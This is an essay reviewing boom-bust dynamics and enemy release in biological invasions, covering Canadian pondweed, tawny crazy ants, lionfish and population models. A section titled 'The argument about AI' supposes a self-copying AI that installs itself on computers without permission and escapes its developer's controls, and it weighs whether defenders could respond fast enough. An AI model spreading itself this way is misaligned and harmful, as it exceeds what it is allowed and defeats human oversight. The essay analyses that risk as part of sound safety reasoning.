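# Boom-bust dynamics and enemy release in biological invasions, and what they suggest about spreading AI

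## Enemy release, boom and bust, and the argument about AI

A biological invasion begins when people carry a species, by accident or on purpose, to a region where it did not live before. Most arrivals fail. Those that establish themselves and spread are called invaders, and some multiply rapidly, then collapse years or decades later. Ecologists often explain this pattern by enemies, meaning the predators, herbivores, parasites and pathogens that reduce a population. In this explanation, the invader booms because it left its enemies behind, and collapses when enemies catch up with it. The idea appeals to people worried about AI systems that might copy themselves from computer to computer, because security teams could act as the enemies. How reassuring it is depends on how often the explanation is true and on what happens before the collapse.

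### Canadian pondweed in Britain

Canadian pondweed (*Elodea canadensis*), a trailing green water plant from North America, is a classic case of boom and bust. According to the Flora of Northern Ireland's *Elodea canadensis*, it was first reported in Europe in 1836, at Waringstown in County Down. *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants*, by the Oxford ecologist Charles Elton (1958), describes its spread in Great Britain. It was noticed in a pond on the Scottish border in 1842, and in the same decade it turned up in Leicestershire, where it had come in on American timber. It then spread into rivers, canals, ditches and lochs all over the country. Fishermen on the Trent could not work their nets. At Cambridge it took extra horses to haul barges through the weed, and one or two bathers got caught in it and drowned. Only female plants grow in the British Isles, so the pondweed spread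 without seed, and every new plant grew from a piece of an old one.

The weed peaked around the 1860s and then declined everywhere, though nobody had brought it under control. It is still easy to find, but no longer a plague.

Elton called the reasons for the plant's decline "quite unknown" and offered two guesses, something genetic or the exhaustion of a scarce nutrient. Simberloff and Ricciardi (2020), in *Foreword to Chapter Six*, their introduction to a chapter of Elton's book, still describe the collapse as a mystery. They add that the plant remains highly invasive in New Zealand despite very low genetic diversity there, which counts somewhat against the genetic guess. Other writers have blamed fungi or nematode worms. Wood, Maczey and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility study for the biocontrol of Elodea nuttallii and E. canadensis*, looked for the evidence behind those claims and found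 none. They also found little damage from invertebrates or disease when they surveyed English sites in 2022. The surveys were small, and a disease that swept through Victorian canals might not have left a trace in 2022, so enemies are not ruled out, but one of the best-known busts in invasion biology may have had nothing to do with them.

Competition from Nuttall's waterweed does not explain the start of the decline either. This close relative now displaces Canadian pondweed in many places, but it reached Britain only in 1966, a century after the peak.

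### Enemy release and enemy accumulation

Enemy release occurs when an invader's population grows faster because it has lost enemies that limited it in its native range. This requires that enemies held the species down at home, that the species lost them in the move, and that the loss raised its population growth. Counting enemies in the two regions shows only whether the species lost some. A plant could lose a dozen parasites and gain nothing if those parasites had little effect on its numbers.

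The evidence for enemy release is usually incomplete, as it is for pondweed. Wood and colleagues describe a comparison between Alaska, where the plant is an invader, and Illinois, where it is native. The Alaskan plants carried fewer of the invertebrates that shred and eat leaves, which is decent evidence that the plant lost enemies. But hardly anyone has studied its enemies in North America, so we don't know whether they limit the plant there, or whether losing them helped it.

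Invading species can gain enemies over time, which is called enemy accumulation. Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues describe two ways this happens in *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions*. Enemies from the native range can arrive later, either on their own or because people deliberately release them, or species already living in the new region can get better at attacking the newcomer.

An introduced species' enemies can arrive long after it does, as happened with eucalyptus in California. Elton wrote that California grew its eucalyptus from seed and so avoided the Australian insects that feed on the trees, while South Africa and New Zealand imported young trees with the insects on them. Simberloff and Ricciardi report that many of the Australian pests appeared in California too from 1983 onward, perhaps because opponents of non-native trees had smuggled them in. This accumulation of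 enemies does not show that the number of trees fell, but people who tell the boom-bust story tend to conflate the two.

### What counts as a boom and a bust

A boom-bust, in the sense that matters most for invasions, is a rapid, large rise of a population followed by a rapid, large and lasting fall. Strayer and colleagues call this the solitary form and divide it into four phases:

- the pre-boom phase, which takes in the time before the invasion and any lag in which the newcomer stays scarce;
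- the boom, when numbers climb quickly;
- the bust, when they drop quickly;
- the post-bust phase, when the population persists well below its peak or disappears.

In the recurring form, the population rises and crashes repeatedly, at regular or irregular intervals. A record of only one rise and one fall isn't enough to distinguish this pattern from a single boom and bust, so it is easy to mistake a temporary low for a permanent decline.

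Strayer and colleagues deliberately set no number for how steep a bust must be, because a tree and a drifting crustacean with several generations a year live on such different timescales. Whether a species is booming also depends on the area considered. The GB Non-native Organism Risk Assessment Scheme's *Elodea canadensis* (2011) reports that dramatic increases of the pondweed have been rare since 1900 and have mostly followed its arrival in man-made waters such as drainage channels and gravel pits. So the plant could still boom in a new gravel pit long after the national boom had ended.

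Ecologists disagree about how common busts are, but they agree more readily that observing a bust is not enough to identify its cause. Some invaders spoil their own habitat. In the Yangtze estuary, smooth cordgrass spread for about five years and then declined as the sediment it trapped raised the ground, so that the tide covered it for less time. Other invaders thrive on disturbed land and decline as the vegetation recovers. Some decline because a competitor that arrived later displaces them, or because people trap and poison them. A population that responds late to its own crowding can also overshoot what its habitat can support and crash without any outside cause.

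Native species can also boom and bust. Oro and Tirabassi (2026), in *Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa*, followed 47 species of waterbird as they recolonized 53 restored wetlands in eastern Spain between 1984 and 2023. Over 75% of the cases they analysed showed a boom and a bust. Their main definition was broad and counted almost any series whose average level rose and later fell. But most of these birds were returning to regions where they had lived before, so the pattern can arise without a species leaving its native range.

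Most of the literature has weaker evidence about causes than its confident tone suggests. Strayer and colleagues reviewed 56 papers on boom-bust dynamics in introduced species and found that researchers had demonstrated a cause in 16 and only proposed one in 35.

### A simple model

The enemy explanation is easier to judge once it is written down. The simplest version takes the standard equation for a population that grows until it runs out of room, and subtracts the deaths that enemies cause:

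dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − aNP

N is the number of invaders and t is time, so dN/dt is the rate at which their number changes. The growth rate r is births minus ordinary deaths, per head, when the invader is rare and has no enemies. The carrying capacity K is the number of invaders at which crowding alone stops growth. P is the number of enemies, and the attack rate a is the share of the invader population that one enemy kills per unit of time.

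As an invented example, suppose r is 1 per year, K is 10,000, a is 0.01, and the population starts with ten invaders. If P is near zero, the last term is negligible and only crowding slows the invaders' growth. In this boom, the population passes 5,000 in about seven years and levels off just under 10,000.

The invader's population falls as enemies build up. For any fixed number of enemies, P, it settles where births balance deaths, at N = K(1 − aP/r). Fifty enemies bring the invader down to 5,000, ninety bring it down to 1,000, and a hundred or more wipe it out. If P rises late and stays high, the result is a solitary boom-bust. If the enemies starve once their prey is scarce, P falls again, the invader recovers, and the boom recurs. If the enemies had been present in large numbers from the first year, there would have been no boom.

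With the same numbers, a small population that faces ninety enemies at home grows at r − aP, or 0.1 per head per year, and takes about seven years to double. If it moves somewhere without enemies, this release cuts the doubling time to about eight months.

### What a bust by enemies requires

In the model, enemies end a boom only if several conditions are met. First, P or a has to rise, either because enemies arrive or because resident species get better at attacking the invader. Nothing in the equation causes this rise, so it has to be assumed, and in a real invasion it may take decades or never happen.

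A bust also requires that extra births or survival, known as compensation, don't make up for the deaths enemies cause. The equation already includes some compensation. With fifty enemies, the invader loses 2,500 individuals a year out of a population of 5,000, but the population holds steady because the survivors have more room and breed faster. Compensation can be much stronger in species that produce far more young than their habitat can hold. In the Hudson River, for example, predation on zebra mussels rose steeply, but their numbers did not fall. A high number of kills is therefore poor evidence of a bust.

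Enemies' control of the invader also depends on it not evolving too much resistance. If resistance halves the attack rate from 0.01 to 0.005, the ninety enemies that had held the population at 1,000 now hold it at 5,500. The invader could also evolve weaker defences. Strayer and colleagues describe the hypothesis that a species free of enemies shifts resources from defence to growth and reproduction. If so, both the growth rate r and the attack rate a rise during the boom, leaving the invader more vulnerable if its old enemies arrive.

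### The argument about AI

A self-copying AI is an AI system that installs and runs copies of itself on computers without permission from its developer or the computers' owners. The hopeful argument about such a system follows the same pattern as enemy release and accumulation, and it has four premises. (1) The system would spread quickly at first because defenders would be unprepared for it. (2) Defenders would adapt by learning to recognise the copies, repairing the weaknesses that let them in, and using defensive AI, meaning AI that finds and repairs weaknesses, detects intrusions or stops other AI systems. (3) They would adapt fast enough. (4) The damage done before they adapted would be recoverable. If all four hold, the system's spread would be an unpleasant but survivable boom followed by a bust.

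The analogy with enemy release is loose because an AI has no native range where enemies once limited it, unless the controls inside the company that built it count as enemies it has escaped. It looks more like a new predator among prey that have no experience of such predators, which Strayer and colleagues list alongside enemy release as another way an invader can boom early. This difference may not matter much for the argument, since unprepared defenders allow a fast start in both cases.

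The premise about speed matters more. The response lag is the time between the start of a spread and the point at which defenders remove copies faster than new ones appear. In the model, N is the number of running copies and K is the number the reachable computers can hold, so the lag ends when aP exceeds r(1 − N/K). The length of the lag matters relative to the doubling time. Ten doublings turn one copy into about a thousand, and twenty turn it into about a million. A defence that takes a month is therefore quick if the copies double every month, but hopelessly slow if they double every day.

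Recoverable damage is another separate condition. Simberloff and Gibbons (2004) reviewed population crashes in introduced species in *Now you See Them, Now you don't!* and concluded that the chance of a spontaneous collapse is no reason to leave an invader alone, except for the few species in which people have seen collapse repeatedly. They also warned that an invader may do lasting harm before its population crashes.

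Invasions that have lasted for decades can test most of this argument. They show whether enemies reliably appear, whether the deaths those enemies cause reduce the invader's population, whether the invader evolves resistance, and which native species go extinct before it declines. Computer worms and recent incidents with AI agents are more direct evidence of how fast human defenders respond than any plant or animal invasion.

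## How often invaders escape their enemies and later decline

Ecologists have counted invaders' missing enemies far more often than they have measured how invaders benefit from their absence. The counts are fairly convincing, and most introduced species seem to leave enemies behind. It is much less clear whether this loss speeds up the invaders' growth, or whether enemies later catch up and reduce their numbers.

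### Enemies lost in the move

Introduced animals have fewer parasites than members of the same species in their native range. *Introduced species and their missing parasites* (Torchin, Lafferty and colleagues, 2003) compared native and introduced populations of 26 species, from molluscs to mammals, and found twice as many parasite species in the native populations. The introduced populations also had a lower percentage of infected animals.

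Invading animals lose parasites in several ways. The few animals that make the journey may not carry them, or the parasites may die out soon after their hosts settle. Some parasites also need a second host species to complete their life cycle, and the new region may not have it. Local parasites only partly replace the lost ones, because many can't infect an unfamiliar host.

Introduced plants also lose enemies, generally escaping more than half of the parasites they have at home, according to *Parasites, pathogens, and invasions* (Torchin and Mitchell, 2004). *A review and meta-analysis of the enemy release hypothesis* (Meijer, Schilthuizen and colleagues, 2016) covers 68 data sets on plant-eating insects and more than 700 plant species. Some data sets compared a plant at home with the same plant abroad, and others compared native and non-native plants growing in the same place. Both comparisons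 can mislead, because a plant's old and new regions differ in climate and much else, and plants that grow side by side often belong to different families, which carry different numbers of insects anyway.

The table gives the pooled differences, measured in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A positive number means more insects, or more damage, on native plants or in the native range.

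| Measure | Native and non-native plants in the same place | The same plants at home and abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Number of insect species | 0.67 (0.46 to 0.89), 16 data sets | 1.59 (−0.19 to 3.37), 4 data sets |
| Number of individual insects | 0.29, not significant, 10 data sets | 0.58 (0.05 to 1.10), 4 data sets |
| Damage to the plant | 0.91 (−1.89 to 3.70), 8 data sets | Too few plants per data set to pool |

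The only precise result is that native plants host more insect species than their non-native neighbours. The difference is 0.67 standard deviations. If the data are roughly bell-shaped, this means that in about 68% of randomly chosen pairs of one native and one non-native plant species, the native hosts more insect species.

All eleven data sets comparing the same plants in their native and introduced ranges also showed more insect species in the native range. But seven of them covered only one plant species, so only four could be pooled. The pooled difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.08), although the paper's abstract describes it as significant.

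The pooled damage figure is almost uninformative because its interval runs from a large difference in one direction to a huge one in the other. One small data set, with two native and four non-native plants, had a difference of more than ten standard deviations, and another had a large difference in the opposite direction.

Plants lose insect species when people move them to a new region, but it isn't clear that insects eat less of them. Most plant-eating insects are specialists that feed on a single genus or even a single species, and these tend to stay behind. But the new region has its own generalists, which eat many kinds of plant and can start eating the new plant straight away.

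Schultheis, Berardi and Lau (2015), in *No release for the wicked*, found that insects damaged invasive plants more than native or harmless introduced ones, which is hard to reconcile with enemy release. They planted 61 species from these three groups in common gardens, where every plant grows under the same conditions, and recorded damage from insects and browsing mammals over three years. If enemy release explained why certain introduced plants become invasive, the invasive species should have had the least damage.

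This weakens the idea that one can recognise a dangerous plant by its lack of enemies. The invasive plants may still have benefited from losing enemies, though. The gardens were all in the introduced range, so they gave no measure of how much damage the same plants suffer at home, and a fast-growing plant can tolerate a lot of leaf damage.

### Whether losing enemies helps

Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012), in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, sorted 106 published tests of enemy release by what they tested. Of these, 84 compared infestation or damage, either between the native and invaded ranges or between groups of species. Only 22 examined whether introduced species gained anything, such as extra weight, from the absence of enemies.

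In this review of six hypotheses about invasions, enemy release did better than several of the others, but support for all six had weakened over time. That often happens when researchers test an idea first on the most promising cases and later on ordinary ones, though other explanations are possible.

Even less is known about how much enemies limit these species in their native range. A direct test removes enemies from some populations in the native range and some in the introduced range, for example with fences or insecticide, and compares how much faster each population then grows. If removal helps a lot in the native range but barely matters in the introduced range, the invader has probably benefited from enemy release. If removal makes little difference in either range, enemies were not limiting the species much in the first place.

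An invader can escape all its enemies and grow only slightly faster if they did it little harm. In the equation from the previous section, suppose again that an invader grows by 1 per head per year without enemies, and that each enemy kills 1% of the population per year. With five enemies at home, it grows at 0.95 and doubles in just under nine months. Without them, it doubles in a little over eight months, a difference that would be almost impossible to detect in the field.

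Ecologists have run most of these direct experiments on land plants, the group where enemy release is least likely, because enemies seem to have particularly weak effects on land plants in their native ranges. Their effects are much stronger on marine organisms and freshwater plants, so waterweeds like Canadian pondweed remain better candidates for enemy release than the experiments on land plants would suggest.

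### How fast enemies accumulate

The clearest evidence of how long enemy release lasts comes from plant diseases. In *Controls on pathogen species richness in plants’ introduced and native ranges*, Mitchell, Blumenthal and colleagues (2010) analysed the fungi and viruses known to infect 124 European plant species introduced to North America. Plants that arrived 400 years ago had six times as many pathogen species as plants that arrived 40 years ago. If a typical plant follows this pattern, five-sixths of the pathogens it has after 400 years reached it after the first 40.

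Time may account for only part of the difference, because plants that arrived long ago have usually also spread further, which exposes them to more pathogens. Schultheis and colleagues had the same difficulty separating time from range in their gardens, where insect damage rose with both the time since a plant's introduction and the size of the area it occupied. Still, in both cases enemies built up over decades to centuries.

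Other evidence suggests that the early advantage can persist for a while. Hawkes (2007), in *Are invaders moving targets?*, grew native species of *Senecio* (ragworts and groundsels) in a common garden alongside introduced ones that had been in Britain for varying lengths of time. Aphids and pathogens attacked the introduced species less than the natives, and the introduced species had more of the root fungi that usually help plants take up nutrients. Schultheis and colleagues saw the opposite, so whether the advantage persists seems to depend on which plants and enemies are studied.

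Enemies can also build up among soil organisms. A plant can change the soil in ways that harm its own kind, an effect called negative soil feedback. Strayer and colleagues cite work by Diez and others (2010) that found this feedback grew stronger over time for non-native plants, but they add that ecologists still dispute how much such changes reduce the plants' abundance.

Local enemies can also adapt to a newcomer. The apple maggot fly originally fed on hawthorn in North America. After people introduced apples about 400 years ago, some flies shifted to the new fruit. Meijer and colleagues describe a more recent case in western Europe, where a native leaf beetle has moved from rowan to the introduced black cherry. Its populations on the two trees are beginning to diverge.

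Native species don't always benefit when an invader acquires new enemies. Kelly and colleagues (2009) note that introduced animals tend to pick up generalist parasites from the local fauna. The invader then becomes an extra host in which the parasites can multiply, and they may spill back into native species. An invader could therefore harm native species more after it acquires parasites than before.

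The invader also evolves, which makes it harder to predict what its enemies will do. In *Contrasting effects of specialist and generalist herbivores on resistance evolution*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2018) pooled 61 common-garden studies, in which researchers grew native and introduced populations of the same plants together. The introduced populations had become less resistant to specialist insects and more resistant to generalists. This affected how much the insects ate but not how well they grew.

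The invader's lost resistance matters only if its old specialist enemies arrive, which may never happen. Meanwhile, the invader is getting better at resisting the generalists already there.

Enemies usually build up too slowly to be a likely explanation for many quick busts. Canadian pondweed in Britain peaked and began to decline within a few decades of the first reports of it. The fungi a plant may collect over four centuries have little bearing on a decline that begins in its third decade. The average pace can mislead, though, because a bust doesn't require a full set of enemies. One lethal disease may be enough. Tawny crazy ants, South American invaders of the southern United States, declined in places after a single disease reached them. A faster build-up doesn't guarantee a bust either, as the Hudson River's zebra mussels show.

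### How common busts are

Strayer and colleagues report that ecologists disagree about how often invaders decline. Williamson (1996) gave several examples, mostly from islands, but thought such declines were uncommon. Simberloff and Gibbons called spontaneous crashes a minor phenomenon. But Davis (2009) described decline after a period of dominance as common, and Aagaard and Lockwood (2016) found severe collapses in many populations of non-native birds.

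Different definitions of a crash don't explain the disagreement. Simberloff and Gibbons counted a crash if people believed that a population had fallen by at least 90% in less than 30 years. Aagaard and Lockwood found that collapses were frequent even under a stricter definition, which required a 90% fall within ten years of the peak.

The difference probably has more to do with where the researchers looked. Simberloff and Gibbons collected reports of crashes, so they would have missed any that nobody recorded, and they complained about how little reliable long-term data they had. Aagaard and Lockwood started from bird counts and used a statistical method that generates many possible histories of a population from uncertain data, then checks how many of them contain a collapse. This should catch declines that nobody had thought worth reporting. But small bird populations can easily fall by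 90%, since a drop from ten birds to one is enough, and birds may not be typical of invaders in general.

Simberloff and Gibbons also asked only about spontaneous crashes, so they didn't count populations that people had trapped or poisoned into decline. Their question is the relevant one for anyone hoping that an invader will go away by itself.

Nobody can yet give a trustworthy percentage. The 56 papers that Strayer and colleagues reviewed can't provide one because ecologists wrote them specifically about booms and busts. A fair estimate would need decades of counts for a large set of invaders chosen without regard to what later happened to them. Of the 54 studies whose length Strayer and colleagues could determine, 22 had records covering ten years or less.

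The public seems to believe that nature tends to return to its original state after an invasion. Strayer and colleagues mention a Dutch survey in which an overwhelming majority held this view. Popular books on invasions often make the same claim.

### How noise can look like a bust

Many reports of busts measure the percentage fall from a population's highest count to the lowest count after it. Populations vary from year to year and counts contain errors, so this method tends to exaggerate declines by comparing an unusually high count with an unusually low one.

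Suppose a population is steady at 100, but chance moves each year's count up or down with a standard deviation of 30. Over 30 years, the highest count will be about 161 on average. If that peak comes near the middle of the record, the lowest of the 15 or so later counts will be about 48. The count will have fallen 70% from its peak even though the underlying population stayed steady.

Strayer and colleagues found the same problem in computer simulations, where the measure often indicated busts in populations that had none, especially when the data were noisy. Smoothing the data helps but doesn't eliminate the problem. In the example above, taking three-year averages still leaves an apparent fall of roughly 40%.

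This casts doubt on a good part of the literature. Of the 29 studies in the review that quantified the decline, nine reported a fall of between 50% and 74%, which ordinary noise could easily produce. Noise is less likely to explain the 16 that reported falls of 90% or more. A steady population with a standard deviation of 30 would rarely produce a count of about 16, which is 90% below a peak of 161. Another 23 of the 56 papers gave only narrative evidence for a bust, with no numerical test.

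A better measure compares averages. Strayer and colleagues suggest splitting the record, after the initial growth has ended, into the last k years and the years before them, and calculating:

B = 1 − (average of the last k years) / (average of the earlier years)

B is 0 if the average hasn't changed and 1 if the population has died out. For the steady population of 100, with 20 early years and ten late ones, B will be within about 0.12 of zero roughly two-thirds of the time. To check whether a larger value could be due to chance, one can shuffle the years at random many times and see how often the shuffled record gives a B at least as large. Starting the record at its highest year would reintroduce the earlier bias. When Strayer and colleagues proposed this test, nobody had properly evaluated it on real busts.

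Methods that look for a shift from one average level to another worked better. In the study's simulations, they rarely found a bust where there was none, but when the true decline began in year 10, they typically detected it only in year 14 or 15.

Oro and Tirabassi's study of Spanish waterbirds found that boom-bust was common or uncommon depending on how strictly it was defined. They first looked for shifts in average numbers in 102 records, each for one species in one wetland. Of these records, 62% showed a single boom and bust, another 15% showed several, and 15% simply rose. Under a stricter definition, numbers had to start below an average of 10 a year, climb above an average of 50 for more than a year, and end below half the peak. Only 13 of the 102 records met it.

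Those were only the successful colonists. Another 538 records had too few birds for this analysis, and in these a species typically stayed for only about four years at a time. Across the whole study, only around a fifth of colonizations lasted. Most newcomers disappeared without ever booming, so a study limited to conspicuous invaders would miss them.

### Other causes of decline

When a real bust occurs, ecologists probably blame enemies more often than anything else, though most papers propose a cause without demonstrating it. In the papers that Strayer and colleagues reviewed, deliberate control by people had the best record of demonstrated cases, but those cases don't show that invaders decline when people leave them alone. Harvesting usually keeps numbers down only while it continues, and sometimes it fails even then. In Yellowstone Lake, 15 years of harvesting non-native lake trout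 didn't produce a bust.

In many lakes, a later invader, the quagga mussel, has replaced the zebra mussel. Zebra mussels spread more easily, but quagga mussels usually outcompete them. If species that spread easily tend to be poor competitors, as some ecologists have suggested, such replacements could be common in places where new species keep arriving. Across much of the Great Lakes, the switch greatly increased the total number of invasive mussels and their effects on other species, including native ones.

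Like smooth cordgrass, some other invaders cause their own decline by changing their surroundings. Nootka lupin in Iceland adds nitrogen to poor soils, making them suitable for cow parsley, another non-native plant, which may then take over. Certain earthworms in northeastern North America may boom while they eat the leaf litter that has built up on the forest floor, then decline once it is gone.

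A standard model for species that breed once a year shows how a late response to crowding can cause a crash. Next year's number is N × e^(r(1 − N/K)), where N is this year's number, and K and r are again the carrying capacity and the growth rate. If K = 100 and r = 3, each individual leaves about 20 descendants in an uncrowded year. A population of 50 rises to 224 the next year, far above what the habitat can support, and then falls to 5, even though the model includes no enemies. An ecologist who stopped counting then would record a bust and miss the recovery to about 93 the following year.

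Genetic problems may also cause declines. Many invasions start from a handful of individuals, and their nearly identical descendants may do well until a new disease or a severe drought hits them all at once. Inbreeding can also take several generations to do visible harm. Low genetic variation may have contributed to the decline of an invasive blackberry in Australia. But some invaders with very little variation have thrived for a long time, so low variation doesn't reliably stop an invasion.

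Habitats can also switch between conditions that suit an invader and conditions that don't. Strayer and colleagues mention lakes in Wisconsin where either invasive rusty crayfish or native sunfish dominate. Each state tends to sustain itself, so moving a lake from one to the other takes a large disturbance. A shift towards sunfish looks like a crayfish bust, but another disturbance could reverse it. Small, isolated places such as lakes and islands may be especially prone to booms and busts, since they can have fewer enemies at the start and run out of food sooner. This is still a hypothesis, but if it's right, the island examples that made the pattern famous are weak evidence about continents.

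Several of these causes can act together, and a recent case from the Baltic shows how hard it is to separate them. Golubkov and Golubkov (2024), in *Dynamics of Marenzelleria spp. Biomass and Environmental Variability*, tracked burrowing worms in the Neva estuary near St. Petersburg. The worms first appeared there in 1997 but multiplied rapidly only from 2009, after a lack of oxygen had killed much of the native life on the bottom. Because they had already been in the estuary for twelve years, the boom probably had more to do with the empty space than with a sudden loss of enemies.

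Researchers sampled seven stations every August from 2014 to 2023, and over that decade the worms' average biomass fell nearly a hundredfold, far more than the 70% drop that moderate noise could produce. Enemies don't look like the main cause, since the worms' deep burrows protect them from fish and other predators. The worms did best in deeper, saltier water and worst where the water was warm and rich in algae. Based on these correlations, Golubkov and Golubkov think that climate-driven changes in the estuary may have contributed to the decline.

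The native animals did not simply recover as the worms declined. In 2023 the total biomass of animals on the bottom was the lowest of the ten years, and diversity was lower when the worms were scarce than when they were abundant.

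## Tawny crazy ants and lionfish: declines after disease arrived

The best evidence that an enemy can end an invasion comes from tawny crazy ants in Texas. Researchers watched a disease reach one population after another, then introduced it to two more. Lionfish in the Gulf of Mexico also declined after a disease appeared, but nobody has been able to run the same experiment on them.

### The ant and its disease

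The tawny crazy ant (*Nylanderia fulva*) comes from South America. Its numbers exploded around Houston in the early 2000s, and Gotzek, Brady and colleagues (2012), in *The Importance of Using Multiple Approaches for Identifying Emerging Invasive Species*, described the city as "virtually overrun" by an ant that nobody had reliably identified. They identified it from body measurements and DNA. According to *Complete chromosome-level genome assembly data from the tawny crazy ant*, it had probably lived in Florida and Texas for several decades by then. If so, losing its enemies can't by itself explain why the boom began when it did.

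*Pathogen-mediated natural and manipulated population collapse in an invasive social insect* (LeBrun, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes infestations several kilometres across, with columns of ants climbing most tree trunks and nests in every available cavity. Most native ant species soon disappear from infested areas. People also report blinded burrowing mammals and missing lizards, though no one has measured the effect on vertebrates.

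The ants in the southeastern United States behave as a single supercolony, in which workers from different nests don't fight and neighbouring nests exchange workers and food. In South America, according to Live Science, the same species lives in separate colonies that fight their neighbours.

In 2015, researchers reported a previously unknown parasite, *Myrmecomorba nylanderiae*, in crazy ants from Texas, Florida and the Caribbean island of St. Croix. It is a microsporidian, a relative of the fungi that lives inside its host's cells and forms spores. Infected workers pass it to the larvae they tend, and adults don't seem to catch it. Nobody knows where it came from. It hasn't been recorded in the ant's native range, so it could be an old enemy that reached the invading ants later or a new one that spread to them from another insect.

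### What happened to infected populations

LeBrun and colleagues followed 15 local populations between 2012 and 2020. Each autumn they set small traps in the ground for 24 hours, counted the ants, and tested for the parasite. Seven populations had the parasite at the first sampling, and six more acquired it later without anyone knowingly introducing it.

All 13 infected populations declined. Eight (62%) vanished, meaning the researchers found no ants even when they searched the ground around the traps. Two more became scarce. From one year to the next, a typical infected population fell by 86%. Uninfected populations fluctuated widely, but their median change was an 11% rise, and none collapsed on the same scale. On average, infected populations went from very high numbers to local extinction within four to seven years of acquiring the parasite.

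That association is strong, but there are other possible explanations for it. Infected populations tended to cover more ground than uninfected ones, although the difference was not statistically significant. A large, old population may be more likely both to pick up a parasite and to run out of food. A population already weakened for another reason may also be easier to infect. In either case, disease and decline would occur together even if the disease did little harm.

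Introducing the parasite solves much of this problem, because the researchers then decide when and where the disease starts. At Estero Llano Grande State Park in south Texas, they put out eight nest boxes containing 3,200 infected worker ants. They laid hot dogs around the exits to attract the local ants, according to *Invading hordes of crazy ants may have finally met their kryptonite* (2022). At a second site, in Austin, they released infected workers onto foraging trails at 15 places.

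The disease reached its maximum extent at both sites in about 200 days. At the park, ant numbers had halved after 328 days and the ants had disappeared after 2.6 years. In Austin, numbers had halved after 464 days and the ants had disappeared after 2.0 years. Populations that stayed uninfected did not tend to decline overall over a similar length of time. Native species have since begun returning to the park.

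The park is the weaker test because some ants trapped there before the introduction turned out to have light infections, so the disease may have already been arriving on its own. In Austin, the researchers had sampled 106 nests on 28 occasions over three years and never found it. Austin is only one clean introduction, but the ants there collapsed as they had after natural infections, and it is hard to think of another cause that would have produced a collapse there at that time.

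### Why crowding helped the parasite

Diseases don't usually wipe out their hosts, because they spread more slowly as hosts become scarce. Suppose that each infected animal infects three others when the population is dense, and that this number falls in proportion to density. Once two-thirds of the animals have died, each infected animal infects only one other, and the outbreak stops growing. Some uninfected animals survive, and the population can recover.

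In the crazy ants, by contrast, the parasite had spread through almost every nest before numbers fell noticeably, so by the time the ants became scarce, few uninfected nests were left to rebuild the population. LeBrun and colleagues attribute the rapid spread to the ants' high density, their genetic similarity, and the movement of workers between nests.

Winter probably killed off the infected colonies, because crazy ants raise almost no young between September and April, and the workers alive in autumn have to keep the colony going until spring. In the laboratory, fragments of infected colonies collected in autumn and winter shrank to a quarter of their size in a median of 68 days, compared with 207 days for uninfected fragments. An infected colony would probably reach spring with too few workers to raise the first brood. The fragments were kept at a constant 26 °C, so workers may die at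 a different rate outdoors in winter. If this explanation is right, the same parasite could do much less damage where the ants breed all year.

Later work from the same research group suggests that a supercolony can be hard to infect. UT Austin's *Destroying Crazy Ant Nest Structure Makes Them Vulnerable to Pathogens* reports that introducing the disease always worked in the laboratory but often failed in the wild because of the structure of the nests. In nests with many chambers, infected workers moved to the edge, avoided other ants, and took up jobs such as removing corpses, which kept them away from the larvae. The researchers now tear a nest apart before adding infected ants, so that all the ants have to move to a new nest together, and they say the introductions have become very reliable.

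The parasite never took hold in those populations, so these failures show that an enemy can arrive without accumulating, but not that the parasite is harmless. *Pathogens and disease defense of invasive ants* (2019) argued that supercolonies carry many diseases yet stay resilient, which may still be true for many invasive ants and diseases.

The species as a whole has not collapsed either. Infestations decline one at a time, and people keep moving the ants to new places, where populations expand for years or even decades before the parasite reaches them.

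### Lionfish in the northern Gulf of Mexico

Lionfish are venomous predators from the Indian and Pacific Oceans that reached American waters through the aquarium trade. They appeared in the northern Gulf of Mexico in 2010, multiplied quickly, and levelled off by the middle of the decade at some of the highest densities in their invaded range. Few native predators eat them, and early studies found that they picked up few parasites.

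On 5 August 2017, a diver off the Florida coast noticed lionfish with open sores. *Precipitous Declines in Northern Gulf of Mexico Invasive Lionfish Populations* (Harris, Fogg and colleagues, 2020) reports ulcers on 40% of the 988 fish examined that month. By the end of 2018, underwater video surveys had recorded declines of 77% to 79% on crowded artificial reefs and 75% on natural reefs, which make up more than 99% of the region's reef habitat. Tournament spearfishers took about 25 lionfish per reef in 2017, 14 in 2018 and 9 in 2019.

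Some of these percentages are measured from unusually high counts, which exaggerates the bust. The 77% fall on reefs off Escambia County is measured from a November 2017 survey that covered only half of the crowded reefs. Measured from the first survey, in June 2016, the fall is 61%. The 79% fall off Okaloosa County is already measured from the first survey there. Several kinds of data show that the decline was real.

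The disease is a plausible cause. Ulcerated females weighed about 9% less for their length than healthy ones, and the sores were most common in late summer, when lionfish in the region put the most energy into eggs. The following May, young fish made up 6% of the catch, compared with 21% to 39% in May of the four previous years with data. The most crowded reefs lost the largest share of their fish, as one would expect if the disease spread by contact.

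But the timing of the ulcers only partly matches the decline. Ulcers were rare by early 2018, affecting fewer than 3% of fish from January to October, yet density on the crowded Okaloosa reefs fell from 14 lionfish per 100 square metres in March to 6 in October. Perhaps the sick fish had already died and dropped out of the samples, or the survivors were still weak but no longer had visible ulcers. A shortage of young could explain why the adults weren't replaced, but not why they disappeared.

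*Cutaneous ulcerative lesions of unknown etiology affecting lionfish* (2023) describes a search that combined tissue examination, bacterial sampling and genetic sequencing but found no infectious agent that explained the sores. The cause may not have been contagious. Without a known pathogen to introduce to healthy lionfish, researchers can't repeat the ant experiment.

The lionfish decline has other possible causes. Hurricane Irma passed through about a month after the first sores appeared, and upwelling cold water lowered bottom temperatures by more than 11 °C at one monitoring site. Crowded lionfish also compete for food and eat each other. Fishing is a less likely cause. Harris and colleagues cite an estimate that catches would have had to rise about a hundredfold from their 2015 level to reduce the regional population substantially, but by 2017 they had risen about eightfold.

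Lionfish also declined elsewhere, sometimes before anyone had reported the disease. In the central Bahamas, *Is the lionfish invasion waning?* (2017) documents falling numbers on most of 64 reefs by 2015, with no culling or fishing to explain them. Off the southeastern coast of the United States, numbers peaked between 2015 and 2017 and then fell until surveys ended in 2021. North Carolina Sea Grant's *Have lionfish numbers peaked on the East Coast?* suggests that there were more lionfish than their habitat could support. The Gulf lionfish might therefore have declined somewhat even without the disease, and the disease may only have made the fall steeper.

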